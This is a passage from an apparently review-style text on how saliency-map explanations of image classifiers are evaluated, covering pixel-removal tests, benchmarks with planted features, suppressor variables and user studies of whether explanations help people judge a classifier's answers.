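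Their remedy is ROAD, "remove and debias", which tries to make the removed pixels hard to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours,

$$x_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{4 direct}} x + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{4 diagonal}} x,$$

plus a little noise. If some neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

The old test gave contradictory results when Rong and colleagues removed the least important pixels first instead of the most important, which is a sign that it was unreliable. With a constant fill, the rankings of eight methods under the two orders had a correlation of −0.01. One variant of integrated gradients was the worst of four under one order and the best under the other. The new fill raised the correlation to 0.61.

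The new fill also made retraining nearly unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. ROAD therefore skips retraining, and scoring one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. This is an improvement because ROAD tests the original network on less conspicuous damage. But consistent rankings can still be wrong, because both removal orders could share a bias.

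Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found evidence of such a bias in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, revised in 2026. They blurred saliency maps before scoring them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet one kind of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A second kind improved them in 74 and 76, respectively. The images included photographs of house numbers, the data in the study most similar to MNIST.

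The likely reason is that smooth maps mark compact regions, which are hard to reconstruct from their surroundings once removed. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph and retrained networks on what was left. Accuracy was 71 per cent when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28 per cent when they formed one random rectangle, though neither pattern depended on the network. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing likewise raised the paper's own method to Grad-CAM's level under ROAR.

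This casts doubt on the good results for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects. Removing a random rectangle would have been a harder baseline to beat than removing random pixels.

### When a damaged digit is another digit

Digits pose a particular problem for these tests because removing part of one can produce another. Erasing the left side of an 8 leaves a proper 3. In Bach and colleagues' experiment, flipping the highest-ranked background pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. Contrastive explanations look for such changes on purpose, but in a removal test these changes make the result harder to interpret.

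The new digit may look normal, so the objection about strange images no longer applies. However, the falling score for 8 now shows mainly that the network can distinguish an 8 from a 3, which its test accuracy had already shown. Someone who had never seen the network could mark the left side of the 8 and do well on this test with any accurate recogniser, so a plausible map scores well whether or not it is faithful.

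A fairer test would swap maps between two equally accurate networks. If a map is faithful, removing the pixels it marks should lower its own network's score faster than removing the pixels marked by the other network's map. Carter and colleagues found that pixels sufficient for one digit network were usually not sufficient for another, which suggests that there would be a difference to detect.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested each method by removing the pixels it marked as evidence for 8 and against 3, then measuring how far the odds moved towards 3. In a second MNIST test, they blacked out the pixels each method marked as least important, which should leave the output unchanged. They included two versions of their own method, FullGrad.

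| Method | Shift in log-odds from 8 to 3 (higher is better) | Change in output, 50% removed (lower is better) | Change in output, 90% removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1.41 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Plain gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad, absolute values | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad, signs kept | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

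The version of FullGrad that keeps the signs came first in one test and third in the other. The order in the first test is weak evidence of a difference between the four methods, because their shifts had a spread of about 18 to 21 around their averages.

The perfect zero for integrated gradients is suspicious because black pixels, which fill nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image, get no attribution with a black baseline. Blacking out the lowest-ranked half of the pixels therefore leaves the image unchanged, whatever the network. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves suspect that the result has to do with MNIST pixels being nearly all black or white.

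The same effect inflates other removal scores on digits. Suppose a program ranks pixels by brightness, without using the network, and an insertion test restores them in that order to a black image. The whole digit is back after about 20 per cent of the steps. If the network then gives its answer a probability close to 1, the area under the curve is at least about 0.8. Any method that ranks ink above background gets this score, whether or not it explains the network, and only the first fifth of the curve can distinguish between such methods. A comparison with random order should therefore keep the ink ahead of the background and shuffle the ink pixels among themselves.

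Researchers still run tests of this kind on digits. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) compares variants of LRP on a modified version of MNIST. It keeps only the highest-ranked pixels, from 1 to 99 per cent of the image, and measures how many images a network with 98 per cent accuracy still classifies correctly.

### How the details of the test change the ranking

The most detailed recent comparison, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), tested seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The network classified about 57 per cent of the 116 test scans correctly.

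They varied how they removed patches. One option was to replace the patch with a "black" value far below anything in the scans. Another was attention masking, which leaves the patch out of the transformer's calculation, so no replacement is needed. They also averaged each method's maps over the three classes so that the comparison was fair to methods whose maps do not depend on the class.

The table gives results for four of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradient over positions. The last two columns show results with attention masking.

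| Method | Deletion, black fill | Deletion, attention masking | Insertion | Deletion, maps averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.512 | 0.505 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 | 0.621 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 | 0.637 | 0.475 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.412 | 0.525 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.421 |

With the black fill, the methods' scores are almost the same, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random order. The black patches are so unlike real scans that they probably ruin the prediction wherever they are placed. Attention masking separates the methods clearly, but it works only on transformers, so it can't be used on the convolutional networks that hold the MNIST records.

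Poolpol and colleagues stress that Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout alternate in first place. For example, Gradient Attention Rollout does better if only the first 30 per cent of the deletion curve counts. These differences are small, and the confidence intervals overlap. The evidence that the choice of class matters is much more convincing. Grad-CAM clearly beats Grad-SAM when each map explains a particular class, but clearly loses to it when the maps are averaged. However, the averaged version also handles negative gradients differently, which may explain part of the reversal.

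Poolpol and colleagues say that the size of the removed regions also affects the results, but they did not vary it. Song and colleagues' experiment with rectangles and scattered pixels suggests that size could matter a great deal.

The score also depends on the network. Arrighi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps scored higher on faithfulness for networks trained to place images of the same class close together than for networks trained in the usual way. Two papers that test the same saliency method on differently trained networks may therefore disagree even if neither made a mistake.

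### What a good score supports

Schinagl and colleagues train their explainer to optimise deletion and insertion directly. This is a sensible way to get good scores, but it makes the scores weaker evidence that the maps are faithful. The quickest way to lower a network's confidence may be to create an odd image that confuses it, much as adversarial changes do. Schinagl and colleagues rank whole regions during training, partly to discourage such shortcuts at the level of single pixels. Another kind of test, such as a benchmark with planted features, would give more persuasive evidence that these maps are faithful.

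People often use removal tests to support a fairly modest claim. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) built a small network that recognises 38 hand signs. They used Grad-CAM with deletion, insertion and randomised weights to argue that the network relies on the hand and not the classroom behind it. Removal tests suit this question well because if covering the highlighted hand lowers the score much more than covering an equally large piece of background, the network probably needs the hand.

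But some of the signs differ only in how far one finger is bent, and a Grad-CAM map is usually too coarse to pick out a finger. The score would be just as good whether the network relied on the finger, the palm or the outline of the whole hand. To find out which, someone would have to change only the bend of the finger in the picture and see whether the network's answer changes.

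## Tests in which the right answer is known

Removal tests start from ordinary images, so nobody knows beforehand which pixels the network used. An experimenter can instead build images in which only certain pixels contain information about the label. A network that accurately classifies new images built this way must be using at least some of those pixels, so a saliency map that mostly marks other pixels is suspect.

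Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built such a test from MNIST. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a square patch of lines unrelated to the label. Either block may be on top. The networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blacking out the patch changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the patch. When the digit was always in the top block, the maps highlighted only the digit.

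Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. Suppose an image has two pixels. One of them, chosen at random, is +1 for the digit 1 and −1 for the digit 0, and the other is zero. A network that computes $x_1 + x_2$ is always right, but its gradient is (1, 1) whichever pixel contains the signal. Shah and colleagues proved that very wide networks with one hidden layer can also have equally large gradients everywhere the signal can occur and zero gradients elsewhere.

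The gradient correctly reflects sensitivity, since a digit in the other block would change the score, but it misleads anyone who wants to know which part of this image produced the answer. The result held for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits together, but not for networks trained to resist adversarial changes. The plain gradient had picked out the right object in Yona and Greenfeld's images of a digit with an added shape, so a method that passes one planted test may fail another.

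### Making sure the network uses the planted feature

A planted feature provides a known right answer only if the network relies on it. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, expected a network that classifies backgrounds to give weight to a foreground object that was correlated with the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, counter that the network could use the background alone, in which case a map that ignored the object would be correct.

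One way to build such a test is to make the original content of the images useless for predicting the label. With digits, one could take images of 3s and 8s, toss a coin to choose each image's new label, and put a white dot in the corner whenever the new label is 8. The digit then carries no information about the label. A network that gets 95 per cent of a large test set right must be using the corner, even in images without a dot, because a missing dot means the label is 3.

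Zhou and colleagues did this with photographs of similar bird species. They blurred part of the image, changed its brightness or hue, or added noise or a watermark, always for one of the two new labels only. Then they calculated the share of the attribution that fell inside the region $F$ where the change could occur,

$$\text{share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|},$$

where $a_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. Of 100 networks, 70 scored above 95 per cent, and for these the share should have been close to 1. None of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came close consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent when the region covered 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have scored 40 per cent.

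The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence indicated the class. The share should also rise during training, as the network comes to depend on the planted change, but it rose steadily only for SHAP with watermarks.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept each original label with probability $r$, so that the birds also helped to predict the label. With neither source of information, accuracy is 0.5. The bird alone gives at most $r$, and the planted change alone gives 1. The change therefore adds 0.5 if it is added before the bird and at least $1 - r$ if it is added after. Averaging the two and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives the change a Shapley share of at least $1.5 - r$, or 70 per cent when $r$ is 0.8. SHAP is supposed to estimate Shapley values, but it followed this pattern only for watermarks and not for the other changes. Its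 values concern the output for one image rather than accuracy, though, so they need not match these shares exactly.

The coin toss guarantees that the network uses the region, but doesn't show which pixels in it the network uses. *XAI-Units* (2025) takes the stricter view that planted data provide a trustworthy answer only for models built by hand, because equally accurate trained models can rely on different features. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses hand-written rules as the classifier. The two-pixel stroke detector from the earlier sections is also built by hand, so we know exactly what it computes, but a method that explains it correctly may still fail on a trained network with thousands of interacting units.

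### Shapes hidden in noise

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid Tetris-like T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in grey images of 64 by 64 pixels. They made 40,000 images for each combination of four tasks and three backgrounds.

| Task | What determines the class |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but they scale the background instead of adding to it |
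| Moved and rotated | A T or an L anywhere in the image, in any of four orientations |
| Exclusive or | Both shapes are always there, and their contrast is either the same or opposite |

The background was random noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and adjusted the contrast of the shapes until average accuracy was above 80 per cent. They left the linear classifier out of the three tasks it cannot solve. They applied 16 explanation methods to images that the networks had classified correctly. For comparison, they scored four maps that do not depend on the network: the outputs of two edge detectors, random numbers, and the image itself.

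No method was best throughout. Most methods scored lower when the background noise was smoothed. With that background, one of the edge detectors beat nearly all the methods in the exclusive-or task and in the task with moved and rotated shapes. Map quality could also differ greatly between networks that were about equally accurate, so a user who picks a network by its accuracy may get worse maps than another network would have given.

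One of the scores was the share of attribution inside the shape, which Zhou and colleagues also used. It suits this test because a network might need only one corner of a T to recognise it. A map that marks just that corner still scores 1, whereas a score based on how much of the T is marked would be low even though the map is correct.

### Pixels that help by cancelling noise

Clark and colleagues attribute the poor scores on smoothed backgrounds to suppressor variables. A suppressor, like the uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, is unrelated to the label but helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature.

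Two pixels are enough to show how this works. Let $s$ be 1 if a stroke is present and 0 if not, and let $n$ be a glare that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of the stroke. The first pixel shows both, and the second shows only the glare:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

The second pixel alone doesn't help predict whether there is a stroke. The first pixel alone allows 75 per cent accuracy, because a value of 1 could mean a stroke without glare or glare without a stroke. But the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ equals $s$, so it is always right. It gives the second pixel a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the first pixel's weight. For a stroke with glare, the image is (2, 1), and integrated gradients with a black baseline attributes 2 to the first pixel and −1 to the second.

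*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for what common methods do in a two-feature case of this kind, and examines which of them assign importance to a suppressor. In the smoothed backgrounds of XAI-TRIS, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, so a network can use a pixel beside the T to estimate the background brightness under the T and subtract it. MNIST has a clean black background, but pen width varies, and a network might use the thickness of one stroke to judge whether ink elsewhere closes a loop or just comes from a thick pen.

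Whether it is a mistake to credit a suppressor depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines a feature as important if it is statistically dependent on the label. By this definition, the second pixel is unimportant and its attribution of −1 is a false positive. But the model uses the pixel. For the image (1, 1), which is glare without a stroke, blacking out the second pixel raises the output from 0 to 1 and changes the answer, so a map that left the pixel out would be unfaithful to the model.

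The definition based on the label also has trouble with the exclusive-or task, where each shape is bright in half the images of either class, so no pixel on its own is related to the label. Clark and colleagues still count the shapes as important, because the class depends on them by construction. This is sensible, but it means a pixel can matter through its combination with others, which is also how a suppressor matters.

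*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a model may use a sensitive attribute only to remove its influence from other variables. An auditor who saw the attribute highlighted might conclude that the model discriminates, when the opposite could be true. So the XAI-TRIS scores are good evidence about whether maps find features related to the label, but they can underrate a map that faithfully shows a network subtracting the background. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) studies suppressors in the same images and in brain scans with artificial lesions.

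### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured what the network uses instead of inferring it from the labels. They drew 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and generated 50,000 training images and 500 test images. To measure how much the network relies on the beak, they drew the same bird without one and recorded how far the logit for its species fell.

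This is a removal test, but it avoids the usual problem of testing the network on images unlike those it was trained on. Half the training images had parts, such as the beak, removed at random. Each of those images was labelled with every species that fits the remaining parts.

The table shows two of the scores for four methods. The first number in each cell measures whether the map marks the parts the network needs and leaves out the rest. The second measures whether the map ranks the five parts correctly. It is $(1 + \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation with the measured drops, so a random ranking would score 0.5.

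| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.95 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.59 | 0.88 / 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.84 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.51 |

None of the four methods ranks the parts much better than chance on ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues conclude that existing methods tend to find the important areas but cannot reliably show how important each one is. They add that a map with one number per pixel may be too simple to describe the network. The measured drops are also too simple, because removing one part at a time, as occlusion does, assigns little importance to parts that can stand in for each other.

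### Cues that the user does not suspect

People often use saliency maps to look for spurious cues, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, that happen to correlate with the label in the training data. A user who already suspects the tag can cover it and see whether the model's answer changes, so maps would be most valuable for finding cues that nobody has thought of.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it moved more than 85 per cent of images from other classes into the cue's class. For a sound network, the figure had to be below 10 per cent for every cue. They then compared maps using SSIM, the measure of visual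 similarity from the randomisation tests. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network uses the tag: its map against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Network ignores the tag: its map against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged images: map of the network that uses the tag against map of the sound one | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

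The maps mark the tag when the network uses it (first row), but also when the network ignores it (second row). With dogs, the plain gradient's map was closer to a map of the tag for the sound network (0.76) than for the one that used the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. With the blurred background, the methods did poorly even though the experimenters knew what to look for.

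The third row concerns a user who has only untagged images. If the two networks' maps look alike, the user cannot tell from them that one network is defective. Guided backpropagation clearly fails this test. The other methods' scores are low enough that the maps must differ, but this is hard to interpret, because the maps of two sound networks trained separately might differ as much. A user also normally has no sound network to compare with.

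Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Among people who had not been told about possible cues, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the sound network a median of 4 and the defective one a median of 3. Those who saw only the network's answers gave both a median of 4. The maps may have made people slightly more cautious, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. Telling people about the cues did not lower the SmoothGrad group's rating of the defective network. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, knew about the cues and saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept chosen by the user.

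*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. Pooling many saliency maps may also help. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into meaningful segments and lists the average saliency of each in a table. On data with planted cues, these tables exposed cues that occurred in only a small fraction of images and hardly affected accuracy. The user doesn't have to guess the cue, since every segment gets a row. But the segmentation has to pick out the cue, which would be difficult for something like a blur.

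### Conspicuous features attract attribution

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the false alarms. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had it, and in the third, none did. The networks trained on the first version clearly learned to use the watermark. Their chance of scoring a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat was 92 per cent on pictures like those they were trained on, but fell to 79 per cent when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

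Adding the watermark to a test picture roughly doubled the relative attribution in that area, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. Across five attribution methods, the watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this attribution, while whether it had been informative or merely common in training explained 2 to 3 per cent. Attribution to the watermark was highest in networks trained on pictures without one.

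This happens partly because some methods multiply by the pixel's value. When Clark and colleagues reversed the number scale so that bright pixels had low values, both Gradient SHAP, a version of expected gradients, and LRP with the ε-rule assigned less attribution to the watermark than to the same area without it. The experiment used absolute attributions, default settings and one type of network, and omitted the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, so it does not show that every map mostly follows brightness.

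Clark and colleagues warn that conspicuous planted features can inflate benchmark scores. An artificial lesion that stands out in a brain scan will attract attribution even if the method reveals little about the network. The shapes in XAI-TRIS's moved-and-rotated task were also highly visible, because the networks needed the contrast. Busy backgrounds may reduce the problem. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes, some very small, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, mainly to challenge coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's.

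### Comparison with removal tests

The results of the two kinds of test agree best for the plain gradient. Besides running their test with planted digits, Shah and colleagues retrained networks on images that showed only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative when fewer than 40 per cent of pixels were kept. This fits the poor result for gradients in ROAR. On photographs of house numbers, however, the pixels with the largest gradients were more informative.

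Tests with a known answer and tests that remove or insert pixels give different results for some methods. Guided backpropagation did worse than random removal in ROAR but was the best of four methods at marking a known tag. RISE beat Grad-CAM in deletion and insertion on a ResNet-50, but the two were about level on the cartoon birds with the same type of network.

Suppressors make removal tests conflict with tests that use planted features, and better experiments cannot resolve this. In the example with glare, deleting the second pixel changes the output, and retraining without it lowers accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent. Removal tests therefore score a map higher for marking this pixel, which XAI-TRIS would count as a false positive. In this case, the removal test is the right one for someone who wants to know what the network's output depends on, and the planted-feature test is the right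 one for someone looking for features related to the label.

Neither Shah and colleagues' digits nor the cartoon birds show how well a map would explain an ordinary 7. Hesse and colleagues recommend also testing methods on natural images, although the methods' scores hardly changed with realistic backgrounds and textures. For digits, the bigger limitation is that the planted answer is a whole object, while the interesting question is usually which stroke or gap mattered. Zhou and colleagues' coin toss could be adapted to test this by erasing a small piece of either the upper or the lower loop of each 8, depending on the coin. An accurate network would have to use those two places, and a good map should mark one or both. Integrated gradients with a black baseline could mark only the place left intact, because the erased pixels would be black.

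## Whether explanations help people judge a classifier

A saliency map can be faithful without helping the person looking at it, so experiments with people are needed to find out whether explanations help. A group at University College Dublin has run several such experiments with digits, using example images instead of heat maps as explanations.

### Errors explained by similar digits

In two experiments with a total of 349 participants, Ford and colleagues showed people digits and the labels that a convolutional network had given them. Only some participants also saw training images that the network processed in a similar way. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies of this kind. Participants rated how correct and how reasonable each label was, how much they trusted the system as a whole, and how satisfied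 they were with it. The share of wrong labels ranged from 3 to 60 per cent.

The examples made a difference only when the network was wrong. People still recognised its errors, but those who saw examples rated them as less incorrect. The examples did not increase trust in the system. Trust depended on how many errors people saw. Kenny and colleagues report that it began to fall at an error rate of 3 per cent, while Ford and colleagues report that it began to fall above 4 per cent.

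The explanations made wrong classifications look more correct. This isn't necessarily a fault. If a sloppy 6 closely resembles several training images labelled 0, then "0" is a more understandable answer than it first seemed, and it is reasonable to rate it less harshly. But someone checking the network's work needs to reject that answer, and the examples made people more inclined to accept it. The search method makes this likely, because it looks for images that match the new one in the features behind the network's answer. For an error, it tends to find the best available evidence for the wrong digit, without showing the viewer the 6s that the image also resembles.

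### Why digits are a hard test of usefulness

An explanation can hardly help people decide which digit an image shows, because they already read digits almost perfectly. It can also do little to help them decide whether to accept the network's answer. The small convolutional network described earlier is right 99.22 per cent of the time, so a person who accepts every answer without looking is right just as often, and no explanation could raise that by more than 0.78 percentage points. Someone who checks 42 randomly chosen images has only a 28 per cent chance of seeing even one that the network got wrong.

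Researchers therefore have to show participants more misclassifications than they would normally see. Even the lowest error rate in the Dublin experiments, 3 per cent, is almost four times the small network's, so users of such a network would rarely see enough mistakes to lose trust as the participants did.

When a digit is legible, an explanation can be useful only for showing people how the network behaves, which they cannot see for themselves. Examples include which 4s the network will misread as 9s, or whether it relies on a mark in the corner. Participants can tell whether a label is correct by reading the digit, which may be why the examples they were shown did not change their ratings of correct labels.

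### Digits that the participants could not read

Explanations can do more to help people identify a digit when they don't know the script. For *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) recruited 96 native English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland and showed them MNIST digits and digits in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka. Participants first saw a labelled reference picture of each digit. They then rated 21 classifications from each script, nine of them wrong, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three similar training images accompanied every classification.

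| Measure | MNIST | Kannada |
|---|---|---|
| Average correctness rating, correct labels | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average correctness rating, wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Correct labels recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average helpfulness rating of the examples, correct labels | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Average helpfulness rating of the examples, wrong labels | 3.49 | 3.71 |

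Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as accepting the label and a rating of 1 or 2 as rejecting it, and apparently left out the 3s. By that measure, participants accepted more than half of the Kannada errors, which is worse than random guessing. Yet they rated the examples for those errors as fairly helpful. Even on MNIST they missed almost a quarter of the errors, probably because networks tend to misread badly written digits, which are hard for people too.

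Ford and Keane conclude that the explanations did not help people find errors in Kannada, the unfamiliar script. But every participant saw explanations, so the study cannot rule out that people would have caught fewer Kannada errors without them. The results do show that three similar digits and a reference picture are a poor substitute for being able to read the script.

### Trust and correct reliance

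Participants in the Kannada study reported about the same trust and satisfaction for both scripts, although they were far worse at catching Kannada errors. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is the act of accepting its answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of "appropriate reliance", which means accepting a system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Catching errors is therefore not enough for appropriate reliance, since a person who rejects every answer catches every error but also rejects the right answers.

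Satisfaction concerns only how people feel about an explanation. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes an experiment in which 65 graduate students rated saliency maps for small pictures of clothing and other objects. They scored each map on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings can help a designer choose between styles of map, but a high trust score is a bad result if the classification is wrong.

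A little algebra shows why even a person's accuracy can mislead. Let $a$ be the share of images in a study that the network gets right. Let $r$ be the share of its right answers that a person accepts, and $w$ the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. The person then judges the network correctly in a share

$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

of cases. Suppose an explanation contains no information and simply makes people more agreeable, so that $r$ and $w$ both rise by $\delta$. Their accuracy changes by $\delta(2a-1)$. For a network that is right 99.22 per cent of the time, 5 percentage points of extra agreement raise accuracy by 4.9 points. If experimenters choose images so that the network is right only a third of the time, the same explanation lowers accuracy by 1.7 points. The gap $r - w$ is a better measure, because it widens only if people become better at telling right answers from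 wrong ones.

### Heat maps and example images compared

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a ResNet-34 network had labelled photographs correctly. Each person saw 30 test images, either from ImageNet generally or from its 120 breeds of dog. The network had labelled a third of the image pool correctly and the rest incorrectly, and half of the mislabelled images were adversarial.

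Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most groups also saw something else. Two groups saw heat maps explaining the network, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. A third group saw maps from a program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the network. A fourth saw the three training images with the predicted label that were most similar to the image being classified.

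| What people saw besides the label | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on dogs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Confidence and conspicuous object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, similar images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM or the conspicuous object. The three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly, so maps that explain the network had no significant advantage over maps that ignore it. On dogs, people did significantly worse with similar images or extremal perturbation than with confidence alone. If people saw the three kinds of image equally often, anyone who rejected every label would have been right about two thirds of the time, more often than any group that judged dogs.

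Nguyen and colleagues also recalculated the results without the adversarial images, weighting the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, a rule that automatically accepted labels above a fixed confidence was right 80.79 per cent of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.79 per cent of the time, and people who also saw a heat map up to 88.77 per cent. On dogs, people who saw similar images now did best, at 82.88 per cent. The automatic rule scored 81.14 per cent, and people who saw confidence alone or a heat map did worse than the rule.

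The results for similar images on dogs probably changed partly because of the effect in the formula. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw explanations generally accepted more labels, except those who saw the conspicuous object. Accepting more labels leads to more mistakes when two thirds of the labels are wrong, but fewer when most are right.

Similar images seem to have helped more on ImageNet than on MNIST because errors on photographs are often easy to spot. When the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the retrieved lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. But a 6 misread as a 0 may look very much like some of the 0s. Dogs can pose the same problem, since a lay person may not be able to tell a retrieved dog's breed from that of the dog in the photograph.

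A smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers found a difference in the same direction as the ImageNet results. The six who saw similar images averaged 76.67 per cent, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68 per cent, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

### Picking the right answer from its explanation

In the experiments with photographs, people could use what they already knew about birds and kettles. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this by hiding the names of the classes and using bird species that most people cannot identify. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. Besides Grad-CAM, they tested BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, classifiers designed to produce their own explanations.

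In one task, people looked at a prediction with its explanation and said whether the prediction seemed right. The table shows these results alongside those for digits. The last column is the gap $r - w$.

| Images and explanation | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similar digits (Ford and Keane) | almost 100 | 23 | 77 |
| Kannada, similar digits (Ford and Keane) | 90 | 57 | 33 |
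| ImageNet, Grad-CAM (Kim and colleagues) | 70.8 | 55.2 | 15.6 |
| Birds, Grad-CAM (Kim and colleagues) | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
| Birds, BagNet (Kim and colleagues) | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet (Kim and colleagues) | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| Birds, ProtoTree (Kim and colleagues) | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |

The gap for MNIST is far larger than the others, but the similar digits account for little of it, because participants could read the numbers themselves. The gaps for birds come closer to measuring what an explanation adds on its own. The gap for Grad-CAM is small enough that it could be due to chance, given how much participants differed.

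Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. They had no group without explanations, so some of the acceptance may reflect a general readiness to say yes. Their second task avoids this problem. Participants saw explanations for four possible classes of the same image and picked the class they thought was correct, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly in 71.2 per cent of cases when the network was right, but in only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong, so the maps gave almost no help in those cases.

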